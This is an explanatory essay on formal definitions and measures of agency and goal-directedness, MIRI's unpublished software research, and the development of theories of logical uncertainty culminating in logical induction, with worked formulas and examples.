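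Further changes show what the mouse is trying to get. If the experimenter gives it cheese wherever it ends up, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so reaching a particular square was only a means of getting cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it also stops responding to where the cheese is, so it was adapting because of what its choice would bring about.

The general procedure changes one part of the world at a time, holds the rest fixed, and records which other parts respond. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, it correctly identifies every agent, decision and goal. One assumption is that agents always respond to a change by choosing the best available policy. Kenton and colleagues specified a mouse that makes the best choice and worked out its responses by hand, so the mouse example couldn't have failed.

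The procedure is more informative when it corrects a diagram that somebody drew for another purpose. In one common design for a learning system, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. The whole system is trained to get reward, so it has an incentive to influence the world. One plausible diagram wrongly implies that it has none, because it treats only the critic as an agent, and the critic is trained only to predict accurately. The procedure finds two agents with different goals. If we leave out the internal details, it finds a single agent with an incentive to influence the world.

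Another correction affected an earlier proposal by Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, and others to reward a recommender system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that the system would have no reason to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If the designers trained the model on past data about how people react to recommendations, the system influences people in a goal-directed way, because a change in how easily people are influenced will change the predicted clicks and therefore what the system recommends.

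They also report cases where the procedure fails. If a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the procedure merges them into one agent. If an agent can affect its own goal only through how another agent responds to its policy, the procedure doesn't identify it as an agent. Both cases violate one of the five assumptions.

A thermostat isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it would behave the same way if someone swapped the heater for a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Similarly, the process of training a game-playing program usually counts as an agent, but the finished program usually doesn't, because it stops adapting once training ends. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get their goal-directedness from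 the process that made them. The definition is less helpful to someone like Filan, who wants to know whether a finished program is optimizing for something dangerous.

A system that fails to adapt may still be an agent. A person who hasn't heard that the world has changed will behave as before, so the experimenter needs a way to let the system learn of the change. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the diagram leaves out what an agent wants, the procedure treats whatever directly causes it as the goal.

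*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses the definition as the basis for "functional agency", which concerns what a system does, not whether it has experiences.

### How far above a coin flip?

Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives a yes-or-no answer about whether a system contains an agent, and someone has to decide which variables count as "mechanisms", meaning settings like the slipperiness of the ice. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that a diagram of the same mouse can include or omit these variables, and that the procedure finds an agent in only one of the two versions. They measure the degree of goal-directedness instead, without using mechanism variables.

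Their measure starts from a guess about what the system wants, written as a utility function. For each level of success, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which assumes as little as possible about the system. This gives a family of predicted behaviours, from completely random to perfect. They pick the member of the family that best predicts what the system does, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

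$$\text{MEG}_{U}(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, and $\pi^{\text{maxent}}$ is a member of the family. Each $D$ is a decision, $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the system knows when it makes that decision, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over what the system actually does.

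The calculation is easy for one choice between two actions. A mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it with probability $p$. For any $p$, the family contains a mouse that goes towards the cheese exactly that often, and no other member predicts the behaviour better. With logarithms to base 2, so that the answer is in bits, the formula becomes

$$\text{MEG} = p \log_2 p + (1-p) \log_2 (1-p) + 1$$

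If the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, the score is

$$0.9 \times (-0.152) + 0.1 \times (-3.322) + 1 \approx 0.53$$

MacDermott and colleagues work the example with $p = 0.8$ and natural logarithms and get 0.19, which is 0.28 bits. Other values are:

| Goes towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
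| 100% | 1 |

The score measures evidence. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese in nine out of ten choices. A mouse that goes towards it 90% of the time is about 40 times as likely to do this as a mouse that flips a coin, and 40 is roughly 2 to the power of 10 × 0.53, where 0.53 is the score.

The table is symmetrical, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time scores the same as one that seeks it 90% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and think it fits the aim of measuring how unlikely a result is to be an accident, since a mouse that nearly always misses the cheese isn't missing it by accident. They add that we could make the score negative for any system that does worse than random. This would matter in practice, because otherwise a system that reliably avoids harming people would get the same score for harm as one that reliably harms them.

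The measure has several properties that MacDermott and colleagues wanted. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because it only changes the units. Random behaviour scores zero, and so does any behaviour that can't affect the goal. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, because a longer series of choices can provide more evidence.

They also prove that if a decision affects a distant goal only through an intermediate result, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the goal. An agent that is goal-directed towards a result next week must therefore also be goal-directed towards the intermediate result tomorrow. This makes goals easier to detect, but the score can't distinguish an end from a means. Kenton and colleagues distinguish them by cutting the link between the two.

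### The mouse on the cliff

MacDermott and colleagues ran their measure of goal-directedness on a laptop in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind pushes it one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. It gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff, and loses 1 everywhere else. They calculated one score using these points. For the other, they used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that gave the system the highest score.

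In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy each time. When they used the actual points as the utility function, the score fell from 37.8 to 21.4 to 16.8, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying, then rose slightly to 18.9 for the largest goal. When they searched for a utility function instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like a system with a narrower, harder goal. With a single goal square, the search found only 34.3, although the actual points, which scored 37.8, should have been among the utility functions it could find. The researchers warn that the search may get stuck and gives only a lower bound.

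In the other experiment, they made the system act at random some of the time. When it did so with probability 0.1, its score with the actual points was only 2.4, compared with 37.8 for the best policy. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but it probably occurs because the measure is based on a model in which agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas a system acting at random is as likely to step towards the cliff as in any other direction. The score from the search was still 26.1, perhaps because the network could learn a utility function in which the cliff is less of a disaster. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent makes mistakes equally often however serious they are, so they would recognize this system as an agent much more easily. The two methods differ here because they make different assumptions about how an incompetent agent behaves, though neither was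 meant to define this.

### What the experimenter has already decided

MacDermott and colleagues say that their goal-directedness score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. It would therefore be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. The score can also be misleadingly low if we leave out the variable that the system's goal is about. They recommend treating the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

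The rock in the pipe is still a problem. If we treat the rock's size as a decision with three options, the result is always the size that blocks the pipe, so the rock gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring a system after changing its surroundings, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from accidental ones, but they leave this for future work.

Toy worlds can also contain only what the definition assumes. The triangle's paths were mostly clear cases of seeking a balloon or following a simple rule, and CliffWorld's best policies came from maximizing the same points that the measure was then used to detect. When the scores match expectations in such cases, we learn that the definition is computable and has no obvious mistakes, but we learn little about systems whose status is in doubt. Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing their verdicts with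 people's judgements, which would be a harder test. The programs that read each other's code were more informative, because nearly all the computer scientists who tried to predict what two DUPOCs do were surprised by the result.

MacDermott and colleagues also need to be able to run different policies in the system's environment, and they expect the calculation may be impractical when the environment has many dimensions. They hope eventually to apply the measure to a neural network's hidden states, so that it takes into account more than the network's behaviour.

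### MIRI's software experiments

In 2017 MIRI began a much more ambitious programme of research with software, which Nate Soares described in the 2018 essay that defined deconfusion. The researchers would build software to test their intuitions, and tools to let them do so quickly and repeatedly. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language that suits abstract mathematical reasoning about programs. They wanted a new foundation for optimization that would be easier to understand than gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks through many small corrections. They also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and to experiment on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer environment.

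Soares thought this work would progress faster than MIRI's earlier theory because good engineers could contribute to it, whereas the theory had needed a rare kind of mathematician. He didn't expect the new optimization methods to sort pictures of cats any time soon. He wrote that none of the staff expected the research to stall soon, and that some hoped it would lead to progress on all of the basic alignment problems.

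MIRI kept most of the results private. Its staff worried that insights about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and they found they could think more freely when they didn't have to consider publication. Soares acknowledged that they would miss useful feedback from outside. He also conceded that the evidence of progress was, for the moment, mostly abstract argument, which demonstrations supported "only weakly".

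According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI called its progress "steady" in December 2019 but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI reported that Soares thought the new directions had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as their main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that it was scaling the work back and looking for new approaches. Of the research it had published that year, MIRI found the mathematical work on Cartesian Frames and Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty, most interesting.

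It's hard to draw lessons from this for small computations in general, because MIRI was trying to replace the foundations of machine learning, not to check a definition on a small example like the mouse. MIRI didn't publish the experiments, so outsiders can't tell whether the work refuted particular ideas or the software was just too difficult to build. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues could identify what was wrong with the method of Orseau and colleagues, and MacDermott and colleagues could do the same for Kenton's, because the definitions and examples were public.

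In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee described a large research push that "didn't pan out". The employee dates it to 2020 and 2021, so it may not be exactly the same project. In the employee's personal opinion, the push was the right bet but produced "(essentially) nothing", while the team working on the theory of agents produced a lot of good research.

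## Listing requirements for a theory of mathematical uncertainty

MIRI's theorists wanted to know how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical statement that it has neither proved nor refuted. Nobody could say what a good answer would look like, so they listed *desiderata*, properties that any acceptable theory should have, and judged each candidate theory against them.

### Knowing the machine but not its output

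Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, describe a box with one chute where a ball goes in and two where it can come out. A complicated machine inside determines which way the ball goes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box has ordinary uncertainty about the world, which thinking alone won't reduce. Someone who knows exactly how the machine works, but hasn't had time to work out where the ball will go, has *logical uncertainty*.

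Ordinary probability theory covers only the first kind. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, arithmetic settles it, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. But the laws of probability include

$$P(A) \le P(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \text{ implies } B$$

so a reasoner who obeys them must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this by 1950. Others later proposed suspending the law until the reasoner finds a proof that $A$ implies $B$. That removes the contradiction, but it doesn't tell the reasoner what probability to assign in the meantime.

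An agent that reasons about programs constantly faces mathematical uncertainty. When it considers a change to its own code, it knows exactly what the new program is but may not know what that program will do. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent could know the complete mathematical description of its universe and still be unsure of most of what follows from it.

Reasoning about such cases means considering things that can't happen. Suppose a program checks whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, has a proof of fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols. It will report either that such a proof exists or that none does. One of those reports is logically impossible, and we don't know which. Soares and Fallenstein therefore ask what a "logically impossible possibility" is, and what probabilities a reasoner should initially give such possibilities.

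### Seventeen requirements

Garrabrant and colleagues call listing desiderata a common tactic when nobody has a solution or knows what would count as one. Researchers write down what intuition says a good reasoner should do, then look for patterns, relationships and incompatibilities among the items. *Logical Induction* collects seventeen from the earlier literature. The main ones are:

- Computable approximability: a program can produce the probabilities and improve them as it runs.
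- Coherence in the limit: after unlimited thought, the probabilities respect logic. "There is an odd perfect number above a million" can't be more probable than "there is an odd perfect number".
- Approximate coherence: the probabilities roughly respect logic much earlier. A program can't output both 0 and 1 on the same input, so the probabilities of those two claims should total at most 100%, even before the reasoner can run the program.
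- Learning statistical patterns: a reasoner that can't calculate the $10^{100}$th digit of pi should give a probability of about 10% to its being a 7.
- Calibration: about 30% of the statements to which the reasoner gives 30% turn out to be true.
- Non-dogmatism: the reasoner doesn't get stuck at 0% or 100% on a statement that it can't refute or prove. Under Bayes' theorem, no evidence can change a probability of exactly 0 or 1.
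- Self-trust: a mathematician working on a hard conjecture expects her future opinion of it to be more accurate than her present one.
- Approximate inexploitability: no bookmaker can, in practice, keep taking the reasoner's money by betting at its own odds. The words "in practice" are necessary because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can always win something.
- Gaifman inductivity: as the reasoner sees more and more cases of a true general rule, its confidence in the rule approaches certainty.
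- Counterpossible questions: when someone asks what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, a mathematician might mention a consequence for elliptic curves. Strict logic allows any answer at all, which is the trouble in the five-and-ten problem.
- Use of old evidence: astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's theory explained it, and it still counted strongly in the theory's favour.

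The other six requirements include running efficiently and spending computing time only on questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt one of the six, that a reasoner who knows something should also know that she knows it, partly because it's unclear where the repetition should stop.

They published this list together with their own answer, so it isn't a neutral test of that answer. But most of the requirements are much older, and their answer doesn't meet all of them. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), keeps only the first twelve, which their answer meets.

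### Describing a reasoner who has finished thinking

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman described the beliefs of a reasoner with unlimited time. Such beliefs are *coherent* if every provable statement has probability 1 and, for any two statements that can't both be true,

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B)$$

Gaifman showed that any coherent set of probabilities is a weighted mixture of all the complete, consistent sets of answers to every question. He also proposed a condition for statements about all numbers:

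$$P(\text{every number has property } F) = \lim_{n \to \infty} P(0, 1, \ldots, n \text{ all have property } F)$$

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. We can check any one number by calculation, so if the conjecture is true, a coherent reasoner is certain of every finite set of cases. If the reasoner also satisfies Gaifman's condition, it must be certain of the whole conjecture, even if no proof exists.

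Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, gave a construction that a computer can approximate. One might number all statements and have a predictor like AIXI's guess the sequence of true and false. But the programs in such a predictor print their output in order, whereas a program that derives theorems finds them in no fixed order and may wait forever for a proof of statement 5. Demski's method builds a random theory instead. As Hahn describes it in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, it works like this:

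1. Pick a statement at random, with probability proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the statement's length.
2. Add the statement to the theory, unless it contradicts the earlier choices or already follows from them.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a statement is the chance that it is true in the resulting theory. These probabilities are coherent, and no statement has probability 0 unless it is logically impossible.

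A computer can't always tell in advance which choices contradict each other, so it sometimes has to take probability away from a statement. The working note *Prior over assertions* describes an initial fear that such a calculation would never settle. It does settle, because the computer adds or removes each portion of probability only once.

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, started from a wish-list that included learning general rules from examples. If a rule has probability 0.01 and we check its first $n$ cases, Bayes' theorem gives

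$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{first } n \text{ cases hold}) = \frac{0.01}{P(\text{first } n \text{ cases hold})}$$

If the denominator falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and on towards 0.01, our confidence in the rule rises from 2% to 10% and on towards 100%. If the denominator never falls below 0.04, our confidence never exceeds 25%. Gaifman's condition ensures that the denominator falls to the rule's initial probability. So learning works if the rule's initial probability is above 0 and Gaifman's condition holds, and Hutter and colleagues prove that both are necessary.

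Hutter and colleagues found that Gaifman's condition conflicts with another requirement on their list, that everything logic allows should get a positive probability. For example, if arithmetic is consistent, we can check that any given number doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction, so Gaifman's condition gives the statement "arithmetic contains a contradiction" probability 0. But arithmetic can't refute the statement, so the other requirement gives it a probability above 0. Hutter and colleagues kept Gaifman's condition and weakened the other requirement.

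Probabilities with the desired properties exist, but no program can calculate them, even approximately. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved this in 2013. Demski's prior avoids the problem because it doesn't satisfy Gaifman's condition.

### Nine statements in ten

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano, Hahn and others tried to find the best starting probabilities for mathematical statements and settled on four requirements. A computer should be able to calculate the probabilities and update them quickly. They should approach a coherent limit as the reasoner considers more statements. No statement of length $\ell$ should get less than $2^{-\ell}$ unless logic requires it. A reasoner who learns that 90% of some statements are true should give each of them about 90%, unless logic rules this out. This last requirement was the hardest to state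 precisely and took up most of the discussion.

If all we know about a set of logically unrelated statements is that 90% are true, a theory should give each one a probability of about 90%. Christiano pointed out that Demski's prior seems to fail this requirement. Suppose we learn that exactly 90% of $10^{100}$ such statements are true. In Hahn's account, Demski's process flips a fair coin for each statement it reaches. After about $2 \times 10^{99}$ flips it has used up all the false answers, so it must make the rest true. The average probability is 90%, but the process tends to reach statements with short descriptions first, and each of those gets about 50%.

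In the discussion *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, a critic replied that Hahn had applied Bayes' theorem wrongly. Suppose there are three statements, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and all eight combinations of true and false are equally likely. If we then learn that exactly one statement is true, we discard the five combinations that don't fit, and each statement has probability 1/3, with no bias towards whichever the process picks first.

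Hahn conceded that he had written the note in a rush and offered a better example. The process can also pick the statement $q$, "exactly one of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is true". Suppose it decides $a$ first, then $q$, then the others. It makes $a$ true half the time, and $q$ is equally likely whether $a$ is true or false. So when $q$ is true, $a$ is true half the time, and $b$ and $c$ are each true a quarter of the time. Each should have probability 1/3 given $q$, so the process is biased, though the bias depends on how early it reaches statements like $q$.

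According to Hahn, Demski's prior could already *generalize*, moving from many cases to a rule such as "90% of these are true". The difficulty was *specializing*, moving from that rule to a single case, especially one that also belongs to another group with a different percentage. Hahn did not describe any of the workshop's fixes as a complete proposal.

### The Benford test

A critic of Soares and Fallenstein's report objected on LessWrong that an ideal set of probabilities can have properties that its computable approximation lacks. The person who had announced the report agreed that the tests should apply to the whole algorithm, and described the desiderata "more as a litmus test" for whether an idea is worth looking into.

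The objection is serious for statements about programs. A method could give absurd probabilities to a program's output until it runs the program, then switch to 0 or 1, and still be coherent in the limit. The next two attempts therefore set requirements for a reasoner's probabilities before it knows the answer.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) uses a sequence of enormous powers of 3 that starts with $3^3 = 27$ and $3^{27} = 7{,}625{,}597{,}484{,}987$. The third number is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. But the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, under which the fraction of numbers that begin with 1 is $\log_{10}(2)$, or about 0.301. Among the first twenty powers of 3, for example, six begin with 1. For a reasoner without time to calculate, 30.1%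 is the only sensible probability that one of these huge numbers begins with 1. To pass the *Benford test*, an algorithm has to work within a time limit and give probabilities that approach $\log_{10}(2)$.

A programmer could pass by typing in 0.301, so the general version covers every sequence of provable or refutable statements that looks like flips of a biased coin. Suppose a quick program $W$, which is $k(W)$ bits long, selects some of the statements, and let $r(m, W)$ be the share of true ones among the first $m$ it selects. The sequence counts as patternless with probability $p$ if there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $W$ and every $m$ of at least 3,

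$$|r(m, W) - p| < \frac{c \, k(W) \sqrt{\log \log m}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The right-hand side is how far the results of a real coin might stray from their expected frequency. It shrinks about 76-fold as $m$ goes from 100 to a million, so no quick program can keep finding a selection in which the share of true statements is noticeably different from the expected one. It is a conjecture that the huge powers of 3 are patternless.

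We can picture the algorithm as a contest over each possible probability for a statement. A challenger names a class of statements that includes this one, and a defender answers with another such class. The algorithm works out what share of the statements in both classes are provable, as far as it has time to settle them, and compares that share with the proposed probability. It chooses the probability that holds up best against its worst challenger, with a penalty for complicated classes. A defender of 30.1% can always answer with the whole sequence of statements about huge powers. If the proposed probability is clearly different, the challenger can name that sequence, and the defender has no simple class that helps.

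The algorithm passes the general test, but its probabilities may not be logically consistent. For a statement that is neither provable nor refutable, Garrabrant and colleagues couldn't say whether the probability converges as we add double negations, which don't change the statement's meaning. They also left open whether any algorithm could both pass the test and approach coherent probabilities.

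### Respecting logic before finding the proof

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, worked on the other half of the problem. Suppose a fast program lists three sequences of statements, $A_n$, $B_n$ and $C_n$, and for each $n$ it is provable that exactly one of the three is true. The main requirement of *inductive coherence* is that the probabilities $M_n$ at stage $n$ satisfy

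$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \left[ M_n(A_n) + M_n(B_n) + M_n(C_n) \right] = 1$$

The proofs may be far too long to find by stage $n$, so the reasoner has to notice the relationship without them. Consider the case where each $A_n$ is a theorem and $B_n$ and $C_n$ are both the same contradiction. The probability of the contradiction has to approach 0, so the probability of $A_n$ must approach 1.

A modified version of Demski's prior meets this requirement. According to the blog post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, its author developed the change with Benja Fallenstein and Demski. The new process picks random programs instead of random statements, treats each program's output as a list of claims, and adds the list if it is consistent with the claims already added. One short program can print an endless series of theorems, so the process is likely to pick it eventually and add the whole series at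 once. The original process would have to pick each theorem separately.

But inductive coherence allows some bad probabilities. The $10^{100}$th digit of pi is exactly one of the digits 0 through 9, so the probabilities of the ten possibilities should add up to 100%. A reasoner could satisfy this by giving 91% to 7 and 1% to each of the other digits. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that they have no reason to expect their algorithm to learn to give each digit 10%. The post *A problem with the modified Demski prior* argues that the prior also does worse than standard methods at predicting ordinary observations, though its author calls the argument a proof sketch with a gap at the end.

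Researchers also recorded candidates they had already given up on. *Maximize worst case Bayes score* proposes choosing the probabilities that score best if an opponent decides which statements are true. It describes the result as worse than both versions of Demski's prior, but presents it for its interesting properties.

### Which requirements conflict

The table compares the attempts with six of the requirements. "Not shown" means that nobody had established the answer.

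| Attempt | A program can approximate it | Coherent in the limit | Respects logic before finding proofs | Learns statistical patterns | Non-dogmatic | Gaifman's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaifman's coherence with his condition (1964) | no | yes | no | not shown | weaker form possible | yes |
| Demski's prior (2012) | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Hutter and colleagues (2012) | no | yes | no | not shown | weaker form | yes |
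| Benford test algorithm (2015) | yes, within a time limit | not shown | not shown | yes, if patternless | not shown | not shown |
| Modified Demski prior (2016) | yes | yes | yes | not shown | yes | no |

The algorithm for the Benford test assigns a probability to a statement based on how often similar statements are true, without directly using what the statement implies. The modified prior handles implications but doesn't necessarily learn frequencies. *Inductive Coherence* said it was "not yet clear how to reconcile" the two approaches. Logical induction met both requirements later that year, which showed that the conflict was between the methods, not the requirements.

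No method can be coherent in the limit, satisfy Gaifman's condition and assign probabilities that a program can approximate, so a theory has to give up one of these requirements.

MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) rates progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). For logical uncertainty together with a related problem about agents that are part of their world, MIRI's staff had predicted 3 for 2015 but afterwards gave it 5. They predicted 5 for 2016, the year of inductive coherence and logical induction, and gave it 5. The staff were rating their own work, including some they hadn't yet written up.

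## How logical induction met the requirements

The earlier attempts tried to build probabilities with the required properties one or two at a time. Later in 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues instead treated a probability as the price of a bet and asked only that nobody should be able to make unlimited money from the prices at limited risk. They designed their algorithm to meet two of the seventeen requirements on their list: that a program can calculate the probabilities, and that no bookmaker can exploit them in practice. They then proved that ten more follow.

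In work published in the 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone who breaks the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't, and so will lose 20 cents. Avoiding every such set of bets is too strict a standard for mathematics, so Garrabrant and colleagues weakened it in two ways. They consider only bookmakers whose strategy a reasonably fast program could calculate, and they object only if the bookmaker's gains can grow without limit while the possible losses stay limited.

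### Prices, traders and plausible worth

A share in a mathematical statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner posts a price for every statement and has to buy or sell shares at that price. The *price* of a statement $\phi$ on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, is the probability the reasoner gives it, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%.

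The reasoner also has access to a slow source of theorems, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a *deductive process*. By day $n$ this process has produced a finite list $D_n$. In their standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

A *trader* is a rule that uses each day's prices to set how many shares of each statement to buy or sell. It is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out its strategy for day $n$ in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$. Its orders must also change smoothly with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't make it jump from buying to selling.

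Many shares stay unsettled for a long time, so we need a way to value them before anyone has a proof. A world is *plausible* on day $n$ if it makes every statement true or false, treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly, and makes everything in $D_n$ true. A trader's *plausible worth* is its cash plus the value of its shares in such a world.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader who buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. It pays \$3.60 and receives \$1.13, so it has spent \$2.47. Its worth in each kind of world is:

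| World | Value of the shares | Worth after subtracting \$2.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach true | 4 − 1 = 3 | \$0.53 |
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach false | 4 | \$1.53 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach true | −3 − 1 = −4 | −\$6.47 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach false | −3 | −\$5.47 |

Until the deductive process produces "1 + 1 = 2", all four rows are plausible and the trader might be down \$6.47. Afterwards only the first two rows remain plausible, so the trader has gained at least 53 cents, even though nobody has settled Goldbach's conjecture.

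A trader *exploits* the prices if the set of all its plausible worths, over every day and every world plausible on that day,

$$\left\{ \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\mathbb{P})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \right\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. Here $T_i(\mathbb{P})$ is what the trader buys and sells on day $i$, including the cash, and $\mathbb{W}$ gives its value in a particular world.

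The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices, given the deductive process. A reasoner whose prices meet the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

A trader can exploit the reasoner even if no share ever pays out. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but can't prove or refute A or B individually. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends \$5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least \$10 in every plausible world. If the reasoner kept offering those prices, the trader's worth would grow without limit.

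### A kind of statement that costs too much

Suppose a quick program lists statements of one kind, and 30% of them turn out to be true, but the reasoner prices each at 90 cents. A trader can sell one share of each without knowing which ones are true. After 100 of them settle, the trader has received \$90 and paid out \$30, a gain of \$60.

The trader also has to limit its risk. Each unsettled share it has sold could cost it 10 cents, because it received 90 cents and might have to pay a dollar. If it sells a share every day while proofs take longer and longer to arrive, the unsettled shares pile up. With 10,000 of them, it is down \$1,000 on those shares in some plausible world. To avoid this, it can sell one share, wait until the deductive process settles the statement, and then sell another. As long as about 30% of the statements it picks are true, it still gains 60 cents per sale on average.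 Its gains grow without limit while its losses stay limited, so a logical inductor can't keep pricing these statements at 90 cents.

The same trader would gain \$20 per 100 statements at a price of 50 cents and nothing at 30 cents. Below 30 cents, a trader who buys would gain instead. Garrabrant and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of true statements approaches a fixed frequency, the average price can't settle at any other value. This also holds for any part of the list that a quick program can pick out. If half of the even-numbered statements were true, for example, their average price couldn't settle at 30 cents.

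### Finding prices that no trader can beat

A criterion that no program could meet would be of little use. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet it for any deductive process, by describing one that simulates the traders and chooses its prices in response:

1. It lists the traders. No program can tell in general whether another program is fast, so the algorithm pairs every program with every possible time limit. A program that doesn't produce a valid strategy in time trades nothing that day. Every efficiently computable trader is somewhere on this list.
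2. It caps their budgets. The algorithm makes a copy of each trader for every whole number of dollars and shrinks any trade that could lose more than the copy has left. Suppose a copy with a budget of \$10 is already down \$6 in some plausible world, and today's trade could lose \$8 there. The algorithm halves the trade. A trader that exploits the prices has limited losses by definition, so one of its copies has a large enough budget to trade exactly as the original does.
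3. It combines the copies into one "trading firm". Trader number $k$ joins on day $k$, and its copy with a budget of $b$ dollars gets the weight $2^{-k-b}$.
4. It looks for prices at which the firm's trade on day $n$ would gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

The weights ensure that the firm as a whole can never lose more than two dollars:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \sum_{b=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k-b} \times b = 2$$

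If any copy made unlimited gains, the firm would too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited amount is still unlimited. For the copy of the third trader with a \$4 budget, the fraction is 1/128. But the prices in step 4 keep the firm's total gains below one dollar, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. The firm therefore can't exploit the prices, and neither can any trader on the list.

Step 4 seems circular, because the firm's orders depend on the prices and the prices have to depend on the orders. Garrabrant and colleagues escape the circle with a rule for adjusting prices. It raises the price of each statement by the number of shares the firm wants to buy, or lowers it by the number the firm wants to sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

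$$\text{new price} = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ \text{price} + \text{shares ordered at that price})\big)$$

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares priced at zero, so neither kind of trade can make money in any world.

A single statement with two traders shows what such a price looks like. At a price of $p$, one trader orders $0.8 - p$ shares and has weight 1/2, and the other orders $0.2 - p$ shares and has weight 1/4. Together they order

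$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - p) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.2 - p) = 0.45 - 0.75p$$

shares, which is zero when $p$ is 0.60. At that price the first trader buys a tenth of a share and the second sells a tenth. The price is an average of their opinions, and the trader with more weight counts for more.

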